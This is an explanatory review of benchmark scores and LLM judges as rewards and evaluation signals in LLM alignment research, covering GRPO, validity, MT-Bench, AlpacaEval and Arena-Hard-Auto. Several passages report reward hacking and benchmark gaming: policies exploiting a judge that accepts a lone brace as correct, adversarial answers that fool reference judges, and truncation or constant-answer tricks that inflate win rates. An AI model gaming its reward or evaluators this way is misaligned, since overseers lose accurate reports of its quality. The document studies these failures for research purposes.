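# Benchmark scores as reward and guide in alignment and reinforcement learning research

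## How a benchmark score becomes something to optimise

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers who build large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use benchmarks to compare models and report progress. In a ground-truth benchmark, the rule checks each answer against a known correct answer or runs a program that tests it. But much of what people want from a chatbot, such as tact or a clear explanation, has no answer key. For these qualities, researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model prompted or trained to score an answer or choose the better of two. An LLM-judged benchmark ranks models by the judge's verdicts.

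Researchers use benchmark scores to report how good a finished model is. Scores also influence which papers look convincing and which training methods stay in use, and in some training runs the model is trained to raise the score itself. The same marking error does different damage in each of these uses.

### Post-training, policies and rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with fragments about executive orders and gambling law. Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, turns such a model into one that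 answers questions.

Post-training usually takes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers to example questions word by word. The next step works on whole answers and needs a signal of which are better. In preference optimisation, that signal is a set of answer pairs with the better answer marked, and a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the better kind. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, a program or another model scores each one, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and an answer's score is its reward. The reward may come from an answer key, a suite of software tests, a model trained on human preferences, or a prompted LLM judge.

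One widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), shows plainly what a reward does. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer *i*:

advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A judge that scores every answer one point too high does no harm, because the algorithm removes the extra point when it subtracts the mean. Errors can affect the policy only if they raise some answers' scores relative to others.

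### Four uses of a score

When a paper uses a score as evidence, the model is already finished, and the score affects what the authors claim and whether reviewers believe it. The authors run the benchmark once or a few times per model, so the score puts no direct pressure on the model, though it may strongly influence the literature. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) write in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that LLM-judged scores have acted as a guiding signal for numerous accepted conference papers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found broad claims of better reasoning, less harm and more accurate responses in the abstracts of papers that report mainly or only such scores.

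A team can also use a score to choose among finished models, which may be versions saved at different moments of training (checkpoints) or runs with different settings. The team scores each candidate once and keeps the top one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes a typical case. Merging two training runs of the larger model raised its mathematics score by 2.9 points over one run and 1.6 over the other, with gains elsewhere too, and the team kept the merged version. Selection is limited to models that have already been trained, and how much pressure it puts on the outcome depends on how many candidates there are and how close they are in real quality.

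Researchers searching for new methods vary the training recipe, for instance the loss function (the formula that training minimises), the mixture of data or the length of a training stage, and check the benchmark score after every trial, perhaps for months. Lambert reports that laboratories call this "hillclimbing". It puts more pressure on the score than a one-off choice does, because each round starts from whatever scored well in the previous one. The Olmo 3 team did this when they taught their model to handle long documents, using a benchmark called RULER to decide which document sources to use, how to pack documents together and how long to train. They kept a different suite, HELMET, for the final checkpoints, though they acknowledge that the two overlap somewhat.

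When the score is used as a reward, training changes the policy's own parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its answers. The algorithm uses the score of every answer the policy writes. One run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) had 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, so the judge gave 76,800 verdicts in a single run of a small model. Each verdict feeds into a change of the policy, and no human reads most of them.

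Preference optimisation falls somewhere between using a judge to choose answers and using its scores as a reward. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for Olmo 3 included 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1, acting as judge, picked the winning and losing responses from a pool of 23 open models. Training on these pairs passes the judge's preferences on to the model, but because the pairs are fixed, the model cannot test new answers against the judge during training.

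### What a score can get wrong

Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a mathematics benchmark. The benchmark is only a proxy for the ability. Psychologists face the same problem when they measure intelligence and personality, and language model researchers have borrowed their vocabulary.

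Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. A written test on traffic law has poor construct validity as a test of driving, even if examiners mark it fairly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence for construct validity.

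Discriminant validity is the degree to which scores for different qualities can be told apart. If a teacher marks essays separately for spelling, argument and originality, but neat handwriting raises all three marks, together they give about as much information as one mark. Something similar seems to happen with LLM judges. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer and colleagues asked judges to mark answers on five criteria, including correctness and style, and the marks for most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93.

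Reliability is how consistently a repeated measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight three times in a row is reliable, even if it always shows two kilos too many. Lambert cites an Olmo 3 finding that most evaluations of post-trained reasoning models have a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points when the set-up is unchanged, so a one-point lead may mean very little. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

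The two kinds of error behind these terms can go into one line. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, follow the social sciences in tying systematic error to validity and random error to reliability. Write Q for the true quality of an answer or a model and S for the score that researchers observe. Then

S = Q + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when someone measures the same answer again. Noise varies between measurements and averages out to zero. This simplification assumes that quality lies on a single scale, which is doubtful for something like helpfulness. Researchers want high quality, Q, but can only see the score, S, so they pick or train for high S.

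When researchers pick the model with the highest benchmark score, they favour lucky results. If ten models are equally good, one still scores highest by chance, and its score overstates how good it is, even if nobody cheats. Picking by score can also favour models whose scores are inflated by bias, but it cannot add to the bias the candidates already have.

Training goes further because the policy keeps writing new answers. Over thousands of answers, most of the noise in the judge's scores cancels out, but bias keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. If the judge overrates a certain kind of answer, the policy gets more reward for writing more of that kind, and it can then write versions that the judge overrates even more.

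Random error can also start to act like bias when a benchmark is reused. Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular LLM-judged benchmark, has 500 prompts. If those prompts happen to suit one method better than another, that is luck in the first comparison. But the same luck affects every later comparison on those prompts, and a team that tunes against them for months can fit its method to it just as it could to bias.

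### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain. Answer A is two correct sentences. Answer B is a correct but rather vague paragraph. Answer C is four paragraphs with headings, and it wrongly claims that air pressure rises with height. The judge scores each answer out of ten and tends to give longer answers higher scores. All the numbers are invented.

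| Answer | True quality Q | Bias | Noise in one run | Score S in that run | Average S over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| B: medium, vague | 7 | 0 | +0.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| C: long, wrong | 3 | +3.5 | +1.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Someone who runs the judge once and keeps the top-scoring answer wrongly picks C. The judge's bias raised C's score close to the top, and random variation put it first. Averaging many runs removes that variation and gives the correct order of A, B, C. The judge is therefore usable for comparing these three answers, even though it overrates C by 3.5 points.

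A policy trained against the same judge can write answers beyond these three, such as answer D, which is C with two more paragraphs of the same. The judge's bias for D is +5.5, so D scores 8.5 on average, one point above A, although its true quality is still 3. Running the judge again does not help, because 8.5 is already its average score for D. The algorithm makes answers like D more likely, and the reward curve shows no sign of the problem.

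The invented judge is plausible. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues altered one model's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto. Putting one wrong fact into each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while compressing each answer as far as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%.

### Reporting a score and aiming at it

Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for what users want, but training against them has still made chatbots much better to use. Goodhart's law, which Lambert quotes in its popular version as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is therefore a little too strong as a rule about training. Problems tend to come later, once the policy has made the improvements that the reward measures properly and can raise its score further mostly by exploiting the reward's errors. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting,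 in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. If a policy has learned to exploit a judge's bias, it will score well on new prompts too, so testing on them with the same judge will not expose the problem.

A measure used only for reporting needs to be roughly right about the answers models write when they aren't being optimised against it. Once it becomes a target, it also has to be right about odd answers that hardly anyone had written before. Experiments show that a measure can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to agree with a larger reference judge. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring and others scored straight away. After training, the two kinds differed little on a fixed test set, but they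 had very different effects when used as rewards. Policies trained with the judges that scored straight away got higher and higher scores from their own judge while the reference judge marked them down. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored well with the reference judge, but did so by writing adversarial answers that fooled it too.

Lyu and colleagues compared two judges on mathematics problems, one with an accuracy of 0.979 and the other 0.933. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in one of three. Three runs each is a small sample, but the cause is visible. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, the less accurate one on 13%. Accuracy measured on ordinary answers barely reflects such a flaw, because these answers rarely trigger it. Of 174,760 answers from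 the untouched starting policy, only 19 matched any of the 14 degenerate patterns that the study tracked. This rarity also makes exploitation less likely to start. The researchers had to plant the patterns in the policy by fine-tuning before any exploitation set in, and they saw none within 300 steps in control runs without planting.

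## How LLM-judged benchmarks work and how alignment papers came to rely on them

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto are three LLM-judged benchmarks that often appear in alignment papers. Each uses an LLM judge in place of human raters, such as the visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site's operators use these votes to rank models. Ranking a model takes more than 10,000 votes, so a research group comparing twenty training runs can't get every run ranked.

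### MT-Bench

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The tested model answers both turns, GPT-4 marks each answer out of ten, and the model's score is the average of the 160 marks. The judge sees only one model's answers at a time, so there is no baseline model.

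GPT-4 was a poor grader of math, even on problems it could solve when asked directly. In a test on ten questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Having GPT-4 solve each problem first and putting that solution into the judge's prompt cut the failures to 3 of 20.

The first results show why people wanted such a benchmark. Alpaca-13B is a version of the pretrained model LLaMA-13B fine-tuned to follow instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Alpaca scored 48.1 and LLaMA 47.0, although only Alpaca is useful as an assistant. On MT-Bench, they scored 4.53 and 2.61. But a little fine-tuning could also raise MT-Bench scores sharply. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on 77 times as much text brought the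 MT-Bench score to 6.00. The researchers concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

### AlpacaEval 2 and length control

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, which its developers picked to resemble what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca. The tested model and a fixed baseline model answer each instruction, and the judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, so a model that the judge rates equal to the baseline gets 50%. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge.

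The raw win rate is easy to change through prompting. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added one line to the baseline model's prompt and compared the resulting answers with its standard ones. The model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

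probability that the judge prefers the model = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

length term = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. The model term is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. The coefficient φ measures how much this model's wins depend on length. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less and less.

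Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline on every prompt and has φ = 0.8 (an invented value). When its answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which gives it a 65% chance of winning. At three standard deviations, the chance is 69%. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts, which gives this model 50%.

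With length control, the baseline's score under the same prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard also changed a good deal. A version of the open Mistral model, trained with DPO and set to return the best of 16 attempts, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, with answers nearly twice as long. After the correction, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 30.0%.

The correction also created a new exploit. A developer can cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the losses to short length and predicts that the model would do well at full length. Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 outputs, and the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps φ small, which lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than triple the original.

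The name "AlpacaEval 2" does not always refer to the same thing. According to *alpaca eval*, the documentation that comes with the software, version 2.0 introduced a better and cheaper judge and the new baseline, while length control is a separate update that is now the default. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference optimisation, uses the name only for the length-controlled version. Readers comparing scores across papers therefore need to check whether each paper reports the length-controlled win rate.

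### Arena-Hard-Auto and style control

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) looked for harder prompts among 200,000 questions from real users of Chatbot Arena. Software sorted the questions into about 4,000 topics, and GPT-4 Turbo checked each question for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The researchers kept questions with at least six of the seven, dropped weak topics, and drew two questions from each of 250 topics. Most of the resulting 500 prompts are well-defined technical problems.

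The baseline is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and the default judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then gives one of five verdicts: the first answer is much better than the second, better, about equal, worse, or much worse. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Arena-Hard-Auto therefore has the judge compare every pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model.

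A statistical model called Bradley-Terry, which gives every competitor a single strength, turns the verdicts into a score:

probability that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of *i* − strength of *j*))

The software finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely, then converts each model's strength back into a win rate against the baseline. A "much better" verdict counts three times as much as a "better" one, as Feuer and colleagues explain in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. A model with 100 strong wins, 300 weak wins, 400 weak losses and 200 strong losses has won 40% of its games, but it scores 37.5% because its weighted wins are 600 and its weighted losses 1,000. Since every model plays only the baseline, the Bradley-Terry strength contains no more information than this weighted share. The software redraws the verdicts at random 100 times to get a 95% confidence interval,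 which typically extends two or three points either side of the score.

Li and colleagues later added style control, which extends the idea behind length control to formatting. They added four terms to the Bradley-Terry model, one for the difference in answer length and three for the differences in the density of headings, bold text and lists. They divided each difference by the total for the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (word pieces) counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

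To test the correction, they told Llama-3.1-70B to answer in as much detail as possible. Without style control, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. A version told to use as much formatting as possible scored almost the same as the ordinary one without style control, but only 34.9 with it. Perhaps the heavy formatting made the content worse, or perhaps the correction lowers the score too much. Without human ratings of those answers, the experiment can't show which. There is a similar doubt about length. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the post that launched Arena-Hard-Auto, acknowledges that more detailed answers may really be more helpful.

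Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, an online collection of results, lists separate Arena-Hard v2 scores for hard prompts and creative writing. The baseline also seems to have changed to OpenAI's o3-mini, because that model scores exactly 50 there, which is what a baseline gets by construction. If so, v2 scores are not directly comparable with scores from the first version.

### Why researchers trusted the scores

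LLM-judged benchmarks are cheap to run. Li and colleagues put the cost of testing one model at $10 for MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 and $20 for Arena-Hard-Auto. AlpacaEval takes under five minutes, according to its documentation. By comparison, GPQA, a benchmark of about 500 expert-written multiple-choice questions, cost over $120,000 to create, and multiple-choice questions can't test whether a model writes a good letter.

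Low-cost LLM judges are of little use if they disagree with people. To measure agreement, Zheng and colleagues collected around 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six models. Excluding ties, the preferences implied by GPT-4's marks matched a human vote 85% of the time, while two humans matched each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 60% and 63%. GPT-4 therefore predicted a person's preference about as well as another person did.

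For the other two benchmarks, the main evidence is that they rank models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena. Researchers usually measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be luck. Li and colleagues compared all three benchmarks on the same 20 leading models:

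| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80, with two turns each | 805 | 500 |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Baseline | none | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 |
| Judge's output | mark out of ten for each turn | probability of a win | one of five verdicts, in both orders |
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.899 | 0.919 | 0.932 |
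| Pairs of models with non-overlapping confidence intervals | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |

The often-repeated 98.6% figure for Arena-Hard-Auto comes from a different comparison, in which Li and colleagues applied style control both to the judge's verdicts and to human votes on hard English prompts.

MT-Bench's column shows that a benchmark can have a high rank correlation and still fail to separate most pairs of models with confidence. Its order of the 20 models looks about right, but its confidence intervals overlap for more than three quarters of the pairs. Li and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter measure. A pair of models counts as +1 if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate it with confidence and agree on the winner, −1 if they confidently disagree, and 0 if either can't separate it. The average over all pairs is 90.9% for Arena-Hard-Auto, 82.5% for AlpacaEval 2 and 26.6% for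 MT-Bench.

All of these figures measure how well the benchmarks compare models from different developers. The 20 models include products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller groups, and their Arena-Hard-Auto scores range from under 10 to over 80. Some are successive versions of the same product, but none differ only in the loss function. In a typical preference-optimisation paper, researchers train one starting model in several ways, and the resulting variants may be very close in quality. Li and colleagues mention checkpoints from a single training run as a case where telling models apart matters, but they didn't include any in this test.

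Published results suggest that agreement would be weaker on such variants. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 and humans agreed on nearly 100% of non-tied votes when two models were far apart, but on only about 70% when they were close, where guessing would give 50%. Correlations also tend to fall as the group of models narrows. Length-controlled AlpacaEval's correlation was 0.98 on the 38 models and 0.919 on the 20 leading ones. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena on eight top models, but this is a Pearson correlation, so it isn't strictly comparable.

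Scores can also be too close to distinguish models reliably. On the leaderboard that LMSYS published with Arena-Hard-Auto, eight models score between 22.8 and 24.8, with confidence intervals of roughly two points either way. A one-point gain from a new method falls within that margin. A ten-point gain is very unlikely to be noise, but in the Llama-3.1-70B experiment, a single line in the prompt raised the score by nine points.

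Arena-Hard-Auto's agreement with human votes also depends on which model is the judge. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo, agreement on the stricter measure fell from 90.9% to 66.7%, and Yi-34B-Chat's benchmark score rose from 23.1 to 46.6. Combining GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 91.5% agreement, slightly more than either judge alone. Teams that switch to a cheaper judge therefore can't simply cite the published correlation.

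### From leaderboard to results table

These benchmarks spread quickly after 2023. AlpacaEval began as an internal tool for developing Alpaca, and by March 2024 its public leaderboard had more than 120 models. Several entries had a preference-optimisation method, such as DPO or KTO, in their names. Later that year, Feuer and colleagues wrote in *Style Outweighs Substance* that many recent papers on post-training relied primarily or exclusively on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto. *RainbowPO*, from October 2024, is a typical example. It combines improvements from several preference-optimisation methods and evaluates the result on AlpacaEval 2 with the benchmark's default judging template.

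Researchers have continued to use these benchmarks since, though the evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner. Wizwand lists Arena-Hard v2 results from September 2025 in which the open model Qwen3-32B scores 44 before further training, 47.5 after a baseline method and 55.6 after the RLBFF method. Like the earlier papers, these results compare variants of one model. Other entries date from January 2026. Such a list shows that researchers still report the scores, but not whether the scores appear in the main results table or in an appendix next to a dozen ground-truth benchmarks.

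In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer and colleagues say that such scores were a "guiding signal" for "numerous" accepted papers, but they don't say how many. Their source is *Style Outweighs Substance*, which has the same first author, and its introduction cites four works from 2024, by Meng, Wang, Wu, Hong and their respective colleagues. These examples show that the practice existed but not how common it was, particularly because the authors picked them to illustrate it. To count such papers, someone would have to go through the preference-optimisation papers that a conference accepted and record which benchmarks support each paper's main claim.

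The term "guiding signal" is also unclear. It could mean that researchers used scores to guide a method's development, or that the scores persuaded reviewers once the method was finished. Neither paper's account of adoption shows that reviewers would have rejected these submissions without the scores.

The first meaning has better evidence because the benchmarks' developers recommended that use. Tatsu Lab's own guide to *AlpacaEval* suggests the tool for running many quick evaluations during model development and warns against relying on it for decisions such as whether to release a model. LMSYS expected Arena-Hard-Auto to help developers tell their checkpoints apart, and remarked that developers generally use benchmarks to select models rather than to certify how good they are. Reporting scores in a published paper's results table is closer to certifying a model than to selecting one.

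The AlpacaEval leaderboard may also show signs of this guidance. When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control, proprietary models mostly moved up, and the biggest falls were among open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the benchmark's bias toward long answers. But human raters also tend to prefer longer answers, so training on human preferences could have made these models wordy even if their developers had never looked at AlpacaEval.

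## What the judge's score measures

A high correlation with Chatbot Arena shows that a judge ranks models much as the site's voters do. It doesn't show which qualities of an answer raise its score, though papers usually claim a specific improvement, such as better reasoning or less harm. Two of the papers already mentioned examined this on Arena-Hard-Auto. *Style Outweighs Substance* compares the benchmark's scores with other tests and examines the effect of altering the answers. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* tests whether a judge's overall verdict follows from the criteria in its instructions.

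### Correlations with ground-truth benchmarks

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard-Auto and two large ground-truth benchmarks, HELM and LiveBench.

| Pair of benchmarks | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
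| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

The two ground-truth benchmarks agree closely with each other, as do the two preference benchmarks, but agreement between the groups is weaker. The judge doesn't cause all of that gap, because human votes also correlate only moderately with HELM (0.68), though the judge's scores correlate with it even less. Subject matter may explain some of the remaining difference, since most Arena-Hard-Auto prompts are technical.

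Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The standard 95% confidence intervals are −0.42 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.40 and 0.25 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81. The formula assumes a random sample of models, which these aren't, but it gives a fair idea of the uncertainty. The pattern is plausible, but the exact gap is unknown. Feuer and colleagues also acknowledge that such figures can't show which kind of benchmark deserves more trust.

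### Five criteria and one overall verdict

To find out what judges reward, the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions. The new template defines five criteria:

- Correctness covers factual accuracy and following the user's instructions, including instructions about style and format.
- Completeness means that the intended reader gets all the information needed to understand the answer.
- Safety means leaving out any part that would break the law or could cause harm.
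- Conciseness means no rambling or unnecessary detail.
- Style means varied vocabulary and sentence structure, a friendly tone, and no formulaic devices such as long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries.

The judge compares the two answers on each criterion, with a short justification, and then gives an overall verdict. The template includes instructions not to favour longer answers or mix criteria, but does not specify how much weight each criterion gets.

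Feuer and colleagues applied this template mainly to versions of Llama-3-8B with different post-training, along with several GPT models and OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022. They then calculated how closely each criterion's scores followed the overall scores across the models. They repeated this with four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
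|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The researchers conclude that judges implicitly reweight the criteria in favour of style and completeness. They think this explains why one fine-tuned 8B model, which answered every prompt in a wordy, didactic and blandly polite way, ranked above GPT-4.

But a correlation across models doesn't show how much weight the judge gives a criterion. If some models in the group are better at everything, their scores on every criterion will rise and fall with the overall score, whichever criterion the judge uses. The near-zero correlation for conciseness is also ambiguous. Judges may ignore brevity, or the shorter answers in this group may have come from weaker models, which would hide a preference for brevity.

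The style mark may also not measure style. Under the template, the judge should mark down long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. Yet a published sample answer from the top-scoring model opens with "What a fantastic idea!", contains half a dozen lists under headings, and ends by wishing the reader good luck. A judge that applied the definition should have given such answers poor marks for style. The high marks suggest that it was recording its general impression of the answer instead. If so, the style mark and the overall verdict are nearly the same measurement, and their correlation of 0.999 doesn't establish that style caused the verdict.

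Feuer and colleagues collected 12,000 individual judgments from GPT-4o and used factor analysis to look for a few hidden dimensions that could account for the correlations among the marks. The largest dimension accounted for about 41% of the variance and reflected correctness, completeness and style almost equally. Two smaller ones, at 12% and 11%, mostly reflected correctness and conciseness respectively. So GPT-4o did distinguish accuracy and brevity to some extent, but much of each mark reflected one shared impression.

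In single verdicts, safety scores were almost unrelated to scores on the other criteria, but across models they correlated with the overall score at 0.73. Most Arena-Hard-Auto prompts raise no safety question, so safety scores seldom vary with the others on a single prompt. When scores are averaged over 500 prompts, however, even a weak shared tendency can produce similar model rankings on safety and overall score.

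### Altered answers

A better way to test what a judge rewards is to change one property of an answer and leave the rest alone. Feuer and colleagues did this in the experiment mentioned earlier, using answers from their top-scoring model, a Llama-3-8B trained on a dataset called Magpie and then with DPO. They altered the facts by hand and told GPT-4o-mini to make the other changes without touching the factual claims. To save money, they also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

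| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| As few different words as possible | 8% |
| One salient fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, rude tone | 96% |

The sarcastic answers lost more than the wrong ones, although most users would presumably prefer a rude answer that is right to a polite one that is wrong. But the changes differ greatly in size. In one published example, a long answer about building a chatbot advises the user to normalise data taken from PDF files. The wrong version reverses that advice and changes nothing else. The sarcastic version changes nearly every sentence, because GPT-4o-mini was told to be as "cynical, sarcastic, rude and jeering as possible" and to try to annoy the reader. The template also calls for a friendly tone, so the judge was right to penalise sarcasm, though a 96% penalty may be too large. A fairer comparison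 would put an error into every paragraph, or a single sarcastic remark into an otherwise normal answer.

The compressed answers also lost some content. The rewriting prompt told GPT-4o-mini to delete helpful tips and comments in code. In the published example, the original explains which library extracts text from a PDF and which extracts structured data, while the short version only names the libraries. Some of the 63% is therefore a fair penalty for missing content. The experiment had no human ratings of the same answers, which would show how much.

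A small drop in score for factual errors can also have two causes. The judge may detect an error but give it little weight, or it may miss the error. Clearer instructions might help in the first case, while the second calls for a judge with more knowledge or access to the correct answer.

More recent work suggests that judges often miss small changes in meaning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others should have changed the verdict because they made a claim broader or more confident, for instance by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits belonged in this second group. Chen and colleagues report that the judges kept their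 verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The judges did better with broader claims than with more confident ones. The task is narrower than comparing chatbot answers, but it also involves a small change of substance in otherwise similar text.

The same paper weakens one argument for trusting judges, which is that they often agree with people. It describes a predictor that sees only the surface form of two answers, yet reproduced 67.4% of the human votes collected for MT-Bench. GPT-4 matched 85% of those votes when ties were left out. The two figures may not treat ties in the same way, but they suggest that a judge could agree with people fairly often without understanding the answers.

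Superficial changes don't always raise a judge's score. Feuer and colleagues added real references to a model's answers, either as a list at the end or spread through the text to match what GPT-4 would probably cite. The scores fell by 49% and 48%, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary. But *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a much cruder approach, giving the same unrelated answer to every prompt, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

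### Whether the criteria explain the verdict

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer and colleagues used nearly the same template with the same five criteria. If a judge follows it, they reason, someone who knows the five marks should be able to predict the overall verdict. They call the degree to which this works schematic adherence. With all marks on a five-point scale, they fit a regression to the single verdicts:

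overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their mean)

R² is 1 if the five marks predict every verdict exactly, and 0 if they predict no better than the average verdict does. A second regression adds squares and products of the marks, in case the judge combines them nonlinearly. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values, and 1 minus that value is the share of variance left unexplained.

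| Judge | R², marks only | R² with squares and products | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

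Each range in the table covers two groups of tested models. On the same group of models, the five marks explain about three quarters of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only about a tenth of DeepSeek-R1-32B's. DeepSeek's marks for correctness and style therefore explain very little about why it preferred one answer to another.

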